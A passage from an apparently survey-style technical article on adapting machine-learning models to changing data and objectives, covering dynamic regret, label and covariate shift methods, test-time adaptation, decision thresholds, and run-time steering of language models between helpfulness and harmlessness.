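| 30 readings | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| 100 readings | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.26 |

The best window has 27 readings and is barely better than one of 30. For a drift of v per step, the best length is about (2/v²)^(1/3). If the mean rose eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and its error almost four times as large, so choosing a window in advance requires knowing the speed of the drift. Adaptive windows don't need this speed in advance because they shrink when the older and newer readings differ by more than chance would explain.

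Forgetting methods keep all the past but give it less weight as it ages. For an average, the update is

m ← λ·m + (1 − λ)·x

where x is the new reading and λ, the forgetting factor, is slightly below 1. With λ = 29/31, or about 0.935, the weighted readings have the same average age and the same noise as a window of 30, so the error is again 0.054. The window has to store 30 readings, while the forgetting method stores only m. The two behave differently after a sudden jump. A window of 30 has no old readings left after 30 steps, but the forgetting method still gives them 13.5 percent of the weight.

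Ensemble methods store models instead of data. They add models trained on recent instances, remove those that have become inaccurate, and adjust the weights of the rest. If a model from last winter is still in the ensemble, its weight can rise again when winter returns, whereas a window of a few weeks no longer contains any winter readings. Storing the models takes memory, which small devices often lack. According to Zhou, most window and ensemble methods also scan their data several times. He describes a forgetting method that discards each instance after a single pass and needs no advance knowledge of the change.

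### Comparing the learner with a moving target

Researchers usually judge such methods by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of some standard of comparison. Static regret compares the learner's models w_1, …, w_T with the single model that would have been best over all T rounds:

static regret = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min over w of Σ ℓ_t(w)

Dynamic regret compares them with a sequence u_1, …, u_T that may change in every round:

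dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

Suppose the mean reading is 0 in summer and 1 in winter, and both seasons are equally long. Under squared loss, the best fixed prediction is 0.5, which differs from the true mean by 0.5 all year. A learner that always predicts 0.5 therefore has zero static regret, but its dynamic regret against the true means is 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

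The comparison sequence must not be too good either. If u_t could be whatever fits round t best, it would simply equal the noisy reading, and no learner could match it. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, warn that this version can encourage overfitting to individual losses. One alternative is to compare the learner with the model that has the lowest risk in each round, which averages out the noise. Another is to allow every sequence but let the bound grow with its path length, the total distance it moves:

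P = Σ ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖

Any bound on dynamic regret must depend in some way on how much the target moves. In the drifting-mean example, the learner with a window of 30 has a dynamic regret of 0.054 per round for as long as the drift lasts, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. A bound can grow more slowly than T only if the target's total movement does too.

### Several step sizes at once

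Online gradient descent, which FESL also uses, needs no window. With ∇ℓ_t as the gradient of the loss, its update is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η·∇ℓ_t(w_t)

The step size η plays the role of the window length. Small steps average out noise, and large ones follow changes quickly. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, cite a 2003 result by Martin Zinkevich that bounds the dynamic regret, for convex losses and up to constants, by

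(1 + P)/η + η·T

With T = 10,000 rounds and a target that never moves, a step size of η = 0.01 gives a bound of 100 + 100 = 200. If the target moves a total distance of P = 99, the same step size gives 10,100, which guarantees almost nothing, while η = 0.1 gives 2,000. The best choice, η = √((1 + P)/T), makes the bound proportional to √(T(1 + P)), but it depends on P, which nobody knows in advance.

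The remedy is a two-layer method. In the lower layer, several learners process the same stream with different step sizes, each twice as large as the one before. The upper layer combines their models the way FESL combines its old and new models. Because the step sizes double, one of them lies between half the ideal value and the ideal value, provided the pool covers the right range. With that step size, Zinkevich's bound is at most 25 percent above its minimum.

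The extra loss is small. FESL's bound for two models extends to N learners, with ln N in place of ln 2. With nine learners and 10,000 rounds, the extra term is about 105, or 0.01 per round. The method computes nine updates instead of one, but it doesn't need to estimate how fast the forest is changing.

### Following class proportions without labels

These updates need a loss, which normally requires labels to compute. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the labels with an estimate. Its method, ATLAS, trains on labelled data before deployment and then receives a few unlabelled instances per round. It assumes label shift throughout, with no new classes.

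Under label shift, a model's average loss on each class stays the same, so its risk in round t is

R_t(w) = Σ μ_t,k · R_0,k(w)

Here μ_t,k is the current share of class k, and R_0,k(w) is the model's average loss on the original labelled examples of that class. ATLAS estimates the shares from the confusion matrix, as Lipton and colleagues do. In the earlier sensor example, 24 percent of trees were flagged, which gave an estimate that 20 percent were diseased. If a candidate model has an average loss of 0.30 on diseased trees and 0.05 on healthy ones, its estimated risk is 0.2·0.30 + 0.8·0.05 = 0.10. ATLAS requires no current labels, but it has to keep the original training data. Bai and colleagues suggest storing a compressed version when memory is limited.

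A small batch gives a noisy estimate. With ten trees per round, the standard error of the estimated disease share is about 19 percentage points. There is also a 6 percent chance that the classifier flags none of the trees, in which case the earlier formula gives a share of (0 − 0.10)/0.70 ≈ −14 percent. ATLAS keeps these impossible values because replacing them with zero would make the estimates too high on average. A negative share reverses the sign of part of the loss, so the estimated risk may no longer be convex. Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent still works, since the estimate is unbiased and the true risk is convex.

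ATLAS applies the two-layer method to this estimate, using nine learners for 10,000 rounds. Let V be the total change in the class proportions, adding up the absolute changes of all the shares from round to round. Unless V is extremely small, the expected dynamic regret is at most of order

V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Suppose the share of diseased trees rises once, from 5 to 15 percent. The healthy share falls by the same amount, so V = 0.2. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, the bound is 0.585·464 ≈ 271, or 0.027 per round. If the diseased share jumps between 5 and 15 percent every 20 rounds, V is about 100 and the bound is about 2,150, or 0.22 per round. V is then 500 times as large, but the bound is only about eight times as large. These figures show how the bound scales, not actual losses, because the missing constants depend on the model and on how well the original classifier separates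 the classes. According to Bai and colleagues, no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

The experiments compared ATLAS with a model that was never updated, three earlier online methods, and a single learner that used the same risk estimate with a small, fixed step size. The table gives the average percentage error on artificial data over 10,000 rounds, with 100 unlabelled instances per round.

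| Change in class proportions | Never updated | Best earlier online method | Single learner, small steps | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, in one direction | 7.87 | 4.70 | 5.35 | 5.44 |
| Regular jumps back and forth | 7.87 | 6.50 | 6.17 | 4.27 |
| Smooth, regular waves | 7.34 | 6.36 | 6.37 | 5.75 |
| Jumps at random times | 7.79 | 6.40 | 5.46 | 4.04 |

ATLAS was clearly better when the proportions changed quickly, but when they changed slowly, the extra learners were a slight disadvantage and an older method outperformed it.

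On six real datasets of images and texts, with simulated jumps at random times and ten instances per round, the single learner's error rate was 0.7 to 9.1 percentage points lower than that of the model that was never updated. ATLAS lowered it by at most another 0.95 points, so most of the benefit came from updating at all rather than from the two layers. Bai and colleagues also tested ATLAS on phone-sensor data for recognising six ways of moving, where it again did better than the earlier methods.

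Unlike a window, an extended version called ATLAS-ADA can use recurring patterns in earlier data. Before each round, it guesses the coming class proportions, for example from those at the same point in the last cycle. When the proportions jumped regularly, this guess lowered the error from 4.27 to 3.39 percent. Poor guesses do little harm, because the worst-case bound keeps the same order. For the forest, the guess for January could be last January's share of diseased trees, which helps with the seasonal changes that Zhou's assumption fits badly.

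### Continuous covariate shift

If the distribution of readings changes but the meaning of each reading does not, the learner needs importance weights that change over time. One reading per round is far too little data to estimate the density ratio that determines these weights, but pooling all past readings mixes many different distributions.

*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats estimating the ratio as a separate online learning problem. Its method, Accous, trains a logistic model to tell current instances from training instances. If the two kinds are equally common and the model gives an instance a 75 percent chance of being current, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This model needs no disease labels, only a record of which instances are current. Accous then uses the weights to retrain the disease model on the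 original labelled data.

The learners in this ensemble use different lengths of history. Some start afresh every round, others every 2, 4 or 8 rounds, and so on, and each stops when its interval ends. Seven learners are active in round 100, the oldest of which started in round 64, and only 14 are active in round 10,000. The upper layer gives more weight to learners that have performed well recently. In a test where the distribution switched at regular intervals, the learners whose intervals matched the time between switches received the largest weight.

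Let V now be the total change in the density of the inputs. The ratio model's dynamic regret is at most of order T^(1/3)·V^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the limited training data. Dividing by T and taking the square root, which is how the proof converts regret into errors in the weights, gives (V/T)^(1/3). The disease model's average excess risk is then at most of order

1/√N + (V/T)^(1/3)

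where N is the number of labelled training examples. With 2,500 examples, 10,000 rounds and V = 10, this is 0.02 + 0.10, again without constants. A longer stream with the same total change reduces only the second term. The guarantee also requires the true ratio to have the form of the logistic model and to stay below a fixed limit. The limit rules out the first winter for a monitor trained only in summer.

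The experiments created covariate shift by mixing two fixed distributions in changing proportions, with five unlabelled instances per round for 10,000 rounds. The table shows the average percentage error when the mixture switched back and forth at regular intervals. The third column gives the error of the best of five methods that used only the current round's data.

| Data | Never updated | Current data only | All past data | Accous |
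|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 37.9 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 36.5 |
| Breast cancer records | 9.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Images of digits | 11.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Small photographs | 34.8 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

On the digits, using all past data was worse than never updating the model. Accous had the lowest average error on all four datasets, although its lead on the diabetes records was much smaller than the variation between runs. But when the breast cancer data changed slowly in one direction, using all past data gave a lower error than Accous (3.6 percent compared with 4.6 percent), because old data remain useful for longer when the change is slow.

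Another test used American school yearbook photographs, in which fashions and the population had changed naturally and gradually. The models learned from photographs taken before 1945 and then received later ones in date order, ten per round. The method that kept all past data did well for about 400 rounds, but then its error rose sharply. Zhang and colleagues report that Accous did best overall.

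ATLAS and Accous rest on different assumptions, and an outbreak in December, which fits neither kind of shift exactly, falls outside both guarantees.

### One learner with a variable step

Maintaining nine models may be too much for a phone or a sensor. Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-ADE*, use a single model per device and adjust its step size. They designed the method for federated learning, in which many devices improve a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device uses the same kind of risk estimate as ATLAS and sets its step size to

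η = η_min + (η_max − η_min)·S

The signal S, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the model's average prediction and average internal features have changed since the previous batch. To compute it, the device needs to store only two short lists of numbers. Park and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods on image and text data.

The signal is less reliable when batches are small or drift is slow. Two batches of ten trees will differ even if the forest has not changed, which enlarges the step unnecessarily. Slow drift produces only a small difference between consecutive batches, even if the distribution has moved far since training. The two-layer method compares step sizes by their accumulated losses, so it can still shift to larger steps when they work better.

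### Sharper bounds

The drifting mean also shows why some losses allow better guarantees. With the best window, the squared error per round is proportional to v^(2/3). Over T rounds, the mean moves a total distance of P = v·T, so the total squared error is proportional to T^(1/3)·P^(2/3). That is less than √(T(1 + P)) unless the mean moves at close to its maximum speed. For 10,000 rounds and a path length of 10, the two expressions are 100 and 332.

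The squared loss is curved, so a small error near its minimum adds very little loss, whereas a linear loss grows in proportion to the error. Earlier work achieved the faster rate for curved losses, including the logistic loss, but with a factor of d^(10/3) for a model with d parameters. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama reduced this factor to d, which for ten parameters is 10 instead of about 2,150.

Their method maintains a probability distribution over all possible models. After each round, it shifts probability towards models with low losses, then mixes in a small share of the starting distribution so that any model can regain probability later. It does not require P as an input. But even for the squared loss, the computation per round grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so the method is poorly suited to a monitor that runs for years.

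Another measure, interval regret, compares the learner with the best fixed model on every stretch of consecutive rounds. Wang and colleagues constructed cases with linear losses where a learner has the best possible interval regret but not the best possible dynamic regret. Many researchers had expected the first to guarantee the second, because such a learner does well on every stretch, however short.

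Suppose the target moves a total distance of 1 over T = 100,000 rounds. One can derive a bound on dynamic regret from interval regret by dividing the stream into B blocks and comparing the learner with one fixed model per block. This construction leaves either regret of order √(T·B) from learning in each block or an error of order T/B² because the fixed models do not follow the target.

| Blocks | Cost of learning | Error of the fixed models |
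|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3,162 | 10 |

The best compromise is about 1,000, while the best possible dynamic regret is of order 316. Wang and colleagues prove that no combination of the interval guarantees can close this gap. They close it instead by running an algorithm with good interval regret over a larger set of models than is allowed, giving it suitably modified losses, and moving each result back to the nearest allowed model. This achieves the best dynamic regret rates, up to logarithmic factors, for both convex and curved losses.

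*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) uses a simpler approach. Its proof replaces the gradually moving target with a random sequence that changes rarely but equals the target on average. Existing algorithms for targets that switch only occasionally therefore also have bounds for targets that move gradually.

### Adapting on unlabelled test data

In deep learning, test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on unlabelled data. The model usually minimises a proxy loss that requires no labels. Tent, a well-known method, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. This helps only if more confident predictions tend to be more accurate.

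Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how long such a model needs to recover after a shift. They define recovery as the point after which, in every later round, the excess risk is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The comparison is with the best model that the proxy could lead to. The recovery time is roughly proportional to

C / (B·α²·ε)

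B is the number of instances per batch, and α measures how well the proxy's gradient agrees with that of the true loss. C is 1 if the instances are independent and larger if successive ones resemble each other. In a simulation with 16 instances per batch, recovery took 322 rounds with α = 0.05, 77 with 0.10 and 19 with 0.20, so each doubling of α cut the time to about a quarter. If the proxy also pulls the model in a systematically wrong direction, some error remains no matter how long the model adapts.

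Tent improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of image corruption in each of three datasets, by 14 to 23 percentage points on average. But when examples from similar classes arrived together, with the strongest grouping, the agreement between the gradients became negative and Tent lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. Zhou and colleagues also associate stronger agreement with larger gains. This holds across the degrees of grouping they tested but not across the three datasets, where the one with the weakest agreement had the largest gain. Grouping is a serious concern for a forest monitor, because neighbouring trees often have the same disease and their readings may arrive together.

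Each shift costs another recovery period. If there are K shifts in T rounds and each recovery takes at most τ rounds, the average chance of exceeding the target error in a round is at most

δ + (K + 1)·τ/T

With δ = 0.05 and τ = 20, this is about 15 percent for 50 shifts in 10,000 rounds and 55 percent for 250 shifts. If shifts continue at the same rate, the figure does not fall as the stream gets longer, and the resulting bound on dynamic regret grows linearly with T.

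Zhou and colleagues conclude that persistent shifts force linear regret. Their theorem doesn't quite prove this, because it gives only a linear upper bound and the regret could grow more slowly. But Wang and colleagues cite a known lower bound that supports the conclusion for convex losses, where no method can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of √(T·P). If the target moves 0.01 per round, P is T/100 and the lower bound is on the order of T/10, even for a learner that receives the true loss after every round.

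### What an average leaves open

A dynamic regret bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds allows an average excess loss of 0.01 per round. The learner may lose an extra 0.01 in every round, or it may match the comparison sequence in 9,900 rounds and lose an extra 1 in each of the 100 rounds after a storm. If the learner never does better than the comparison sequence, at most 1,000 rounds can have an excess loss above 0.1, but the bound doesn't determine which ones. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which estimates hidden preferences from a series of decisions, notes about its own bound that low regret "does not imply pointwise recovery", meaning that the estimate may be far from the true value at any given time.

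The recovery time is more informative here because it limits how long the bad period after a shift can last. With δ = 0.05, however, each later round may still have a 5 percent chance of exceeding the target error, and these failures may come one after another. There is also no guarantee during the recovery period, which may be the most important time for a forest owner because a new outbreak is still small enough to contain.

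## Changing what the model is meant to optimise

During an outbreak, a forest owner will probably accept more false alarms than usual, because an infected tree that the model misses can infect its neighbours. The model that was best last month may then no longer be the best.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trees are diseased. The model gives each tree a probability of disease and flags every tree whose probability is above some threshold. The table compares two thresholds.

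| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased trees found | 20 | 40 |
| Diseased trees missed | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Cost, if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 610 | 260 |

The low threshold flags 70 more trees, of which 20 are diseased. Accuracy falls because the model gains 20 correct answers and loses 50. The cost also falls, because the 20 fewer misses reduce it by 400 and the 50 extra false alarms add 50. If the cost of a miss were twice that of a false alarm, the high threshold would have the lower total cost, at 70 compared with 80. A program that never flagged a tree would have a higher accuracy than the low threshold, at 0.95, but a cost of 1,000.

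Zhou wants a trained model to switch smoothly from one objective to another without anyone collecting new data and training a new model. How hard this is depends on whether the new objective concerns only the final decisions, and on how precisely the user can state it.

### When a new threshold is enough

Accuracy, F1 and cost depend only on which trees the model flags. A new threshold is often all they need if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that 30 percent of the trees with a predicted probability of 0.30 really are diseased, and so on for every other value. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss. Flagging a tree with probability p costs (1 − p)·c_FA on average, and ignoring it costs p·c_M, so flagging is cheaper when

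p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_M)

With costs of 1 and 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Accuracy weights both errors equally, so its threshold is one half. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) reviews similar rules for other measures. For balanced accuracy, the best threshold is the share of the positive class, which is 5 percent here.

F1 equals twice the number of diseased trees found, divided by the number of flagged trees plus the number of diseased trees. Flagging one more tree that has probability p of being diseased adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. In the example, 29 percent of the extra trees were diseased, which is more than half the earlier F1 of 0.50, so F1 went up. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that the best threshold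 for calibrated probabilities is half the maximum F1. If the maximum is 0.53, the threshold is about 27 percent. Better sensors that raised the maximum to 0.80 would raise the threshold to 40 percent, even though the owner's wishes had not changed.

Nobody knows the maximum F1 beforehand, so in practice practitioners try different thresholds on labelled data. The probabilities then don't need to be calibrated. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score is good enough if it ranks the instances in the same order as their true probabilities.

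A threshold cannot separate trees that have the same score. Suppose the model gives 100 trees a 10 percent chance of disease, but the 50 on wet ground really have an 18 percent chance and the other 50 a 2 percent chance. The score is calibrated, since on average 10 of the 100 trees are diseased. With the costs above, flagging all of them would cost 90 in false alarms. Flagging only those on wet ground would cost 41 in false alarms and 20 for the one diseased tree missed, or 61 in total.

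*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loss the grouping loss. The paper gives a formula for the loss from poor calibration and bounds for the grouping loss, and users can estimate both from data. The estimates indicate whether recalibration would remove most of the excess loss or the model needs further training.

Threshold rules have other exceptions. If the share of diseased trees has changed, the probabilities need the correction for label shift before any threshold rule applies. For some complex measures, simulations in *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) suggest that the best classifier makes some of its decisions at random. A new threshold also doesn't change the energy that the sensors use or the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

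### Correcting an existing classifier

If the new measure requires a different ranking, the model itself has to change. Li, Tsang and Zhou (2010), in *Efficient Optimization of Performance Measures by Classifier Adaptation*, keep the existing classifier and add a correction to it. Their method, CAPO, accepts any classifier f′ that answers +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy:

f(x) = sign[f′(x) + w·x]

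If f′ classifies a tree as healthy (−1), a correction w·x of 0.6 gives −0.4 and leaves the classification unchanged, while a correction of 1.3 gives 0.3 and reverses it. CAPO penalises large weights w, which keeps the new classifier close to the old one unless a change improves the new measure enough to outweigh the penalty.

Measures such as F1 are hard to train for because they are not sums of separate losses for each tree. The harm from one more false alarm depends on how many there already are. CAPO therefore compares complete labellings of the training set, an approach that Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2005. Let y be the true labels of all the trees, y′ any list of labels for them, and Δ(y, y′) the loss under the new measure, such as 1 − F1. Each list has a score

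S(y′) = Σ y′_i · (f′(x_i) + w·x_i)

which is highest for the labels that the corrected classifier would give. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · max over y′ of [Δ(y, y′) + S(y′) − S(y)]

where C determines how much the new measure counts compared with staying close to the old classifier. The maximum is never smaller than the actual loss, because the corrected classifier's own labels are one of the lists y′ and score at least as high as the true labels. It is also convex in w, so training has no misleading low points.

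For 1,000 trees there are about 10^301 possible labellings. The algorithm considers only a short list of them, which is empty at first:

1. It finds the best w for the labellings on the list.
2. With this w, it looks for the labelling that makes the expression in brackets largest.
3. It adds that labelling to the list and returns to step 1, unless the improvement would be smaller than a set tolerance.

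Step 2 is feasible because F1 depends only on two counts, diseased trees found and false alarms. With 50 diseased and 950 healthy trees, these counts have 51 · 951 = 48,501 possible combinations, and sorting the trees by score gives the best labelling for each combination.

Li and colleagues tested CAPO on five datasets, using four measures for each. The table shows F1 before and after the correction for two kinds of starting classifier. It also shows F1 for Joachims's linear method, which has no starting classifier.

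| Dataset | Support vector machine, before | After | Neural network, before | After | Linear method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN1 (competition data) | 0.7544 | 0.7620 | 0.2643 | 0.5753 | 0.5565 |
| Faces | 0.4665 | 0.4658 | 0.1768 | 0.2281 | 0.2056 |
| News texts | 0.7729 | 0.7730 | 0.1439 | 0.7455 | 0.7375 |
| DNA | 0.8943 | 0.8955 | 0.9659 | 0.9659 | 0.8451 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.9613 | 0.9611 | 0.7486 | 0.8188 | 0.8012 |

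Most of the neural networks improved a lot, but only to about the level of the linear method, so their final performance probably came mostly from the correction. Good starting classifiers gained almost nothing. The best corrected classifier, including one that combined three starting classifiers, never beat the best uncorrected one by more than 0.0004 in F1 on any dataset. Li and colleagues also did not test the simplest alternative, which was to give the starting classifiers a new threshold.

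The benefit was clearer for the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The best corrected classifier had an AUROC about 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the best uncorrected one on four of the five datasets. CAPO was also fast once the starting classifiers were available. Choosing its settings for F1 on the DNA data took 58 seconds with three starting classifiers, compared with more than 10,000 seconds for the linear method. A non-linear version of Joachims's method did not finish within 24 hours for any measure except accuracy.

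Starting with classifiers that already did well on the new measure made little difference to the final result. An owner can therefore reuse a model trained for accuracy. The correction still requires labelled examples, which a monitor no longer has if it discards its data.

### Objectives known in advance

If the owner knows from the start that both errors and energy will matter, the team can prepare several monitors and switch between them later. Suppose it has four:

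| Monitor | Errors (%) | Energy (units per day) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 8 |

D is not worth keeping, because B makes fewer errors and uses less energy. Among the other three, fewer errors come with higher energy use. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

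The usual way to search for the front is to minimise a weighted sum, w·errors + (1 − w)·energy, for different values of w. This never finds B, whose sum is always 7. A's sum is 10 − 8w, which is below 7 when w is above 0.375, and C's is 2 + 8w, which is below 7 when w is below 0.625. Every value of w meets at least one of these conditions.

An owner who can accept at most 8 percent errors and 8 units of energy needs B, since A uses too much energy and C makes too many errors. Alternating between A and C would average 6 percent errors and 6 units of energy, which is better than B, but it would break one of the limits every day. Minimising errors among the monitors that meet the energy limit would find B directly.

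Such gaps cannot occur if both losses are convex in the model's weights, but error counts and energy use generally aren't. Weighted sums also give unevenly spread results. In the example, every w below one half gives C and every w above it gives A, so trying eleven evenly spaced values of w would find just two monitors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis on this problem.

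Evolutionary algorithms don't need weights. They keep a collection of models, create new ones by randomly changing or combining existing ones, and discard any model that another one beats. B would survive, because no other monitor is at least as good on both objectives. *Preference Based Adaptation for Learning Objectives* (Ding and Zhou, 2018) described such algorithms as usually heuristic and lacking guarantees. Four years later, Zhou pointed to an evolutionary algorithm with a provably better approximation guarantee than conventional algorithms. An approximation guarantee limits how far a result can fall short of the best possible one, but it does not ensure that a search will find the whole front.

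### When the user can only compare models

An owner may not be able to say how many false alarms a missed tree is worth, but may still know which of two models worked better. Ding and Zhou infer the objective from such comparisons. They assume that it is a weighted sum of K known element losses, such as one for misses and one for false alarms:

L_w = w_1·l_1 + … + w_K·l_K

The weights cannot be negative, and the sum may include an extra term that keeps the model simple.

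In the basic version, each list of weights w has length 1 and a value to the user of w·θ*, where θ* points in the direction of the ideal weights. The probability that the user prefers the model for w to the model for w′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·θ* − w′·θ*)))

Suppose θ* is (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, 0) have a value of 0.6, and the weights (0.8, 0.6) a value of 0.96. There is only a 59 percent chance that the user prefers the better model, so a single answer gives little information.

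The algorithm, DL²M, repeats four steps:

1. It adds random noise to its current estimate of θ*, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.
2. It uses the resulting direction as the new weights and trains a model for them.
3. It asks the user whether this model is better than the previous one.
4. It adjusts the estimate to make the user's answer more probable.

The noise makes the algorithm try unfamiliar balances. The user compares each new model with the previous one, so each question requires only one new model. Over T comparisons, the regret is at most of order K^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from two element losses to ten therefore raises the bound about elevenfold.

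Training a new model from scratch for every question would be slow, so Ding and Zhou also propose Adapt-Boost. It starts from K models, each trained on one element loss, and builds the new model in many small steps. Each step adds either one of these models with a small correction or a correction alone, whichever most reduces the current loss. Models trained on losses with low weights get smaller steps, so they contribute less.

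The main experiment used six datasets in which an instance can have several labels. One element loss concerns ranking an instance's correct labels above its wrong ones, and the other concerns ranking the instances that have a label above those that do not. Each of four performance measures served in turn as the hidden objective. A program simulated the user by comparing models on validation data, and the algorithm updated the weights 20 times. The table gives the average rank of each of the six methods over the 24 combinations of dataset and measure.

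| Weights of the two losses | Training | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instance ranking only | ordinary | 5.71 |
| Label ranking only | ordinary | 4.21 |
| Equal | ordinary | 3.67 |
| Equal | Adapt-Boost | 2.83 |
| Learned from comparisons | ordinary | 2.42 |
| Learned from comparisons | Adapt-Boost | 1.58 |

Both parts of the method helped, even though Adapt-Boost used half as many training iterations as ordinary training. The gains varied a lot between datasets. Compared with equal weights and ordinary training, the full method lowered one measure of ranking errors from 0.299 to 0.254 on the emotions dataset, but only from 0.182 to 0.181 on CAL500. On Corel5k, label ranking alone had a slightly higher average precision (0.281) than the full method (0.280).

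This program judged every pair of models by a fixed measure, so a forest owner would be harder to learn from. With only two weights to find, one could also have tried 20 pairs on the validation data and kept the best, but the experiment did not include this alternative. Separate simulations did use random answers, but Ding and Zhou made them more consistent by multiplying the difference between the two values by 100, so that the user in the example would choose the better model almost every time. The algorithm converged quickly with ten element losses and suitable settings, but did worse with 100 losses, where the simulations ran for up to 50,000 rounds.

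The algorithm also can't discover an objective outside its list. If the owner mainly cares about energy and the element losses measure only misses and false alarms, no choice of weights expresses that preference. Ding and Zhou suggest that future work relax the assumption of a weighted sum.

### Setting the balance of a language model at run time

Developers often train language models with reward models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These qualities can conflict, since refusing to answer is usually harmless but unhelpful, and users want different balances between them. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the goal as adapting a model at the time of use, without retraining, to how much weight a user gives each quality.

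Some pairs of objectives do not need an adjustable balance. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two objectives ranked a pair of answers to the same prompt in opposite orders. In data scored by people, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on 3 percent of answer pairs, and training improved both at every weighting of the two. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77 percent, and no weighting improved both in the main experiment. The count predicted the results poorly for data scored by GPT-4, where the objectives mostly agreed but the second objective still got worse at every weighting. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and suppressing the repetition raised the scores for both objectives.

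Lee and colleagues distinguish three ways of setting the balance when one is needed.

| Approach | How it sets the balance | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Merging weights | averages the weights of models trained for single objectives | one model per objective, all with the same architecture and starting point |
| Combining outputs | averages the models' predictions for the next word | running every model for every word |
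| Conditioning | gives the balance to one model as an input | training that model on many balances |

Merging avoids training on intermediate balances, but averaging two good networks does not always produce a good one. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging single-objective models often causes sharp trade-offs, and attributes this to the models' weights drifting too far apart during separate training. Its remedy is to train each model on data that favours one objective but includes the others. Tsoi and Dönmez found that neither merging nor choosing the existing model with the nearest balance consistently matched a model trained directly for the target balance.

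Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train the parts together while mixing them in different proportions. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the original network and gives each objective t an adapter, a pair of small matrices A_t and B_t. For a balance λ, the weights of a layer are

W(λ) = W_0 + (α/r) · Σ λ_t · B_t · A_t

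where W_0 holds the frozen weights and α/r is a constant scale. During training, the method picks a balance, generates a group of answers with the corresponding mixture, and scores every answer on all the objectives. It then reinforces the answers with the best weighted scores. Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme balances. Afterwards, a user changes the balance by changing λ.

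LambdaMix standardises the scores for each objective before weighting them. Suppose three answers score 2, 4 and 6 for helpfulness and 30, 20 and 10 for harmlessness, and the user weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3. Without standardisation, the weighted scores are 10.4, 8.8 and 7.2, so the least helpful answer ranks first only because the harmlessness scores are larger numbers. Standardisation changes the helpfulness scores to −1, 0 and 1 and the harmlessness scores to 1, 0 and −1. The weighted scores are then −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the most helpful answer ranks first.

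The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, at eleven balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison method writes the balance into the prompt. Hypervolume is the area of score pairs that at least one setting matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point.

| | LambdaMix | Balance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at equal weights | 5.586 | 5.380 |
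| Harmlessness at equal weights | 8.487 | 8.164 |
| Range of helpfulness across settings | 1.931 | 0.300 |
| Range of harmlessness across settings | 1.982 | 0.379 |
| Settings that no other setting beats | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Hypervolume | 0.8735 | 0.7760 |

The difference in range matters most to a user who wants to change the balance, because the prompt hardly affected the scores. At equal weights, LambdaMix also beat all ten models that Karouzos and Aletras trained separately for fixed balances. But on Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B the range of harmlessness was only 0.319.

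Putting the balance in the prompt can work better when the model is trained differently. MAESTRO, a method from Lee and colleagues, uses instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains more often on the balances that the model currently handles worst. With the older LLaMA-2-7B, it reached a hypervolume of 10.59 on one test of harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.48 for the best merging method. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven balances. The two studies don't test each other's methods, and their hypervolumes are on different scales, so their results don't show which approach is better.

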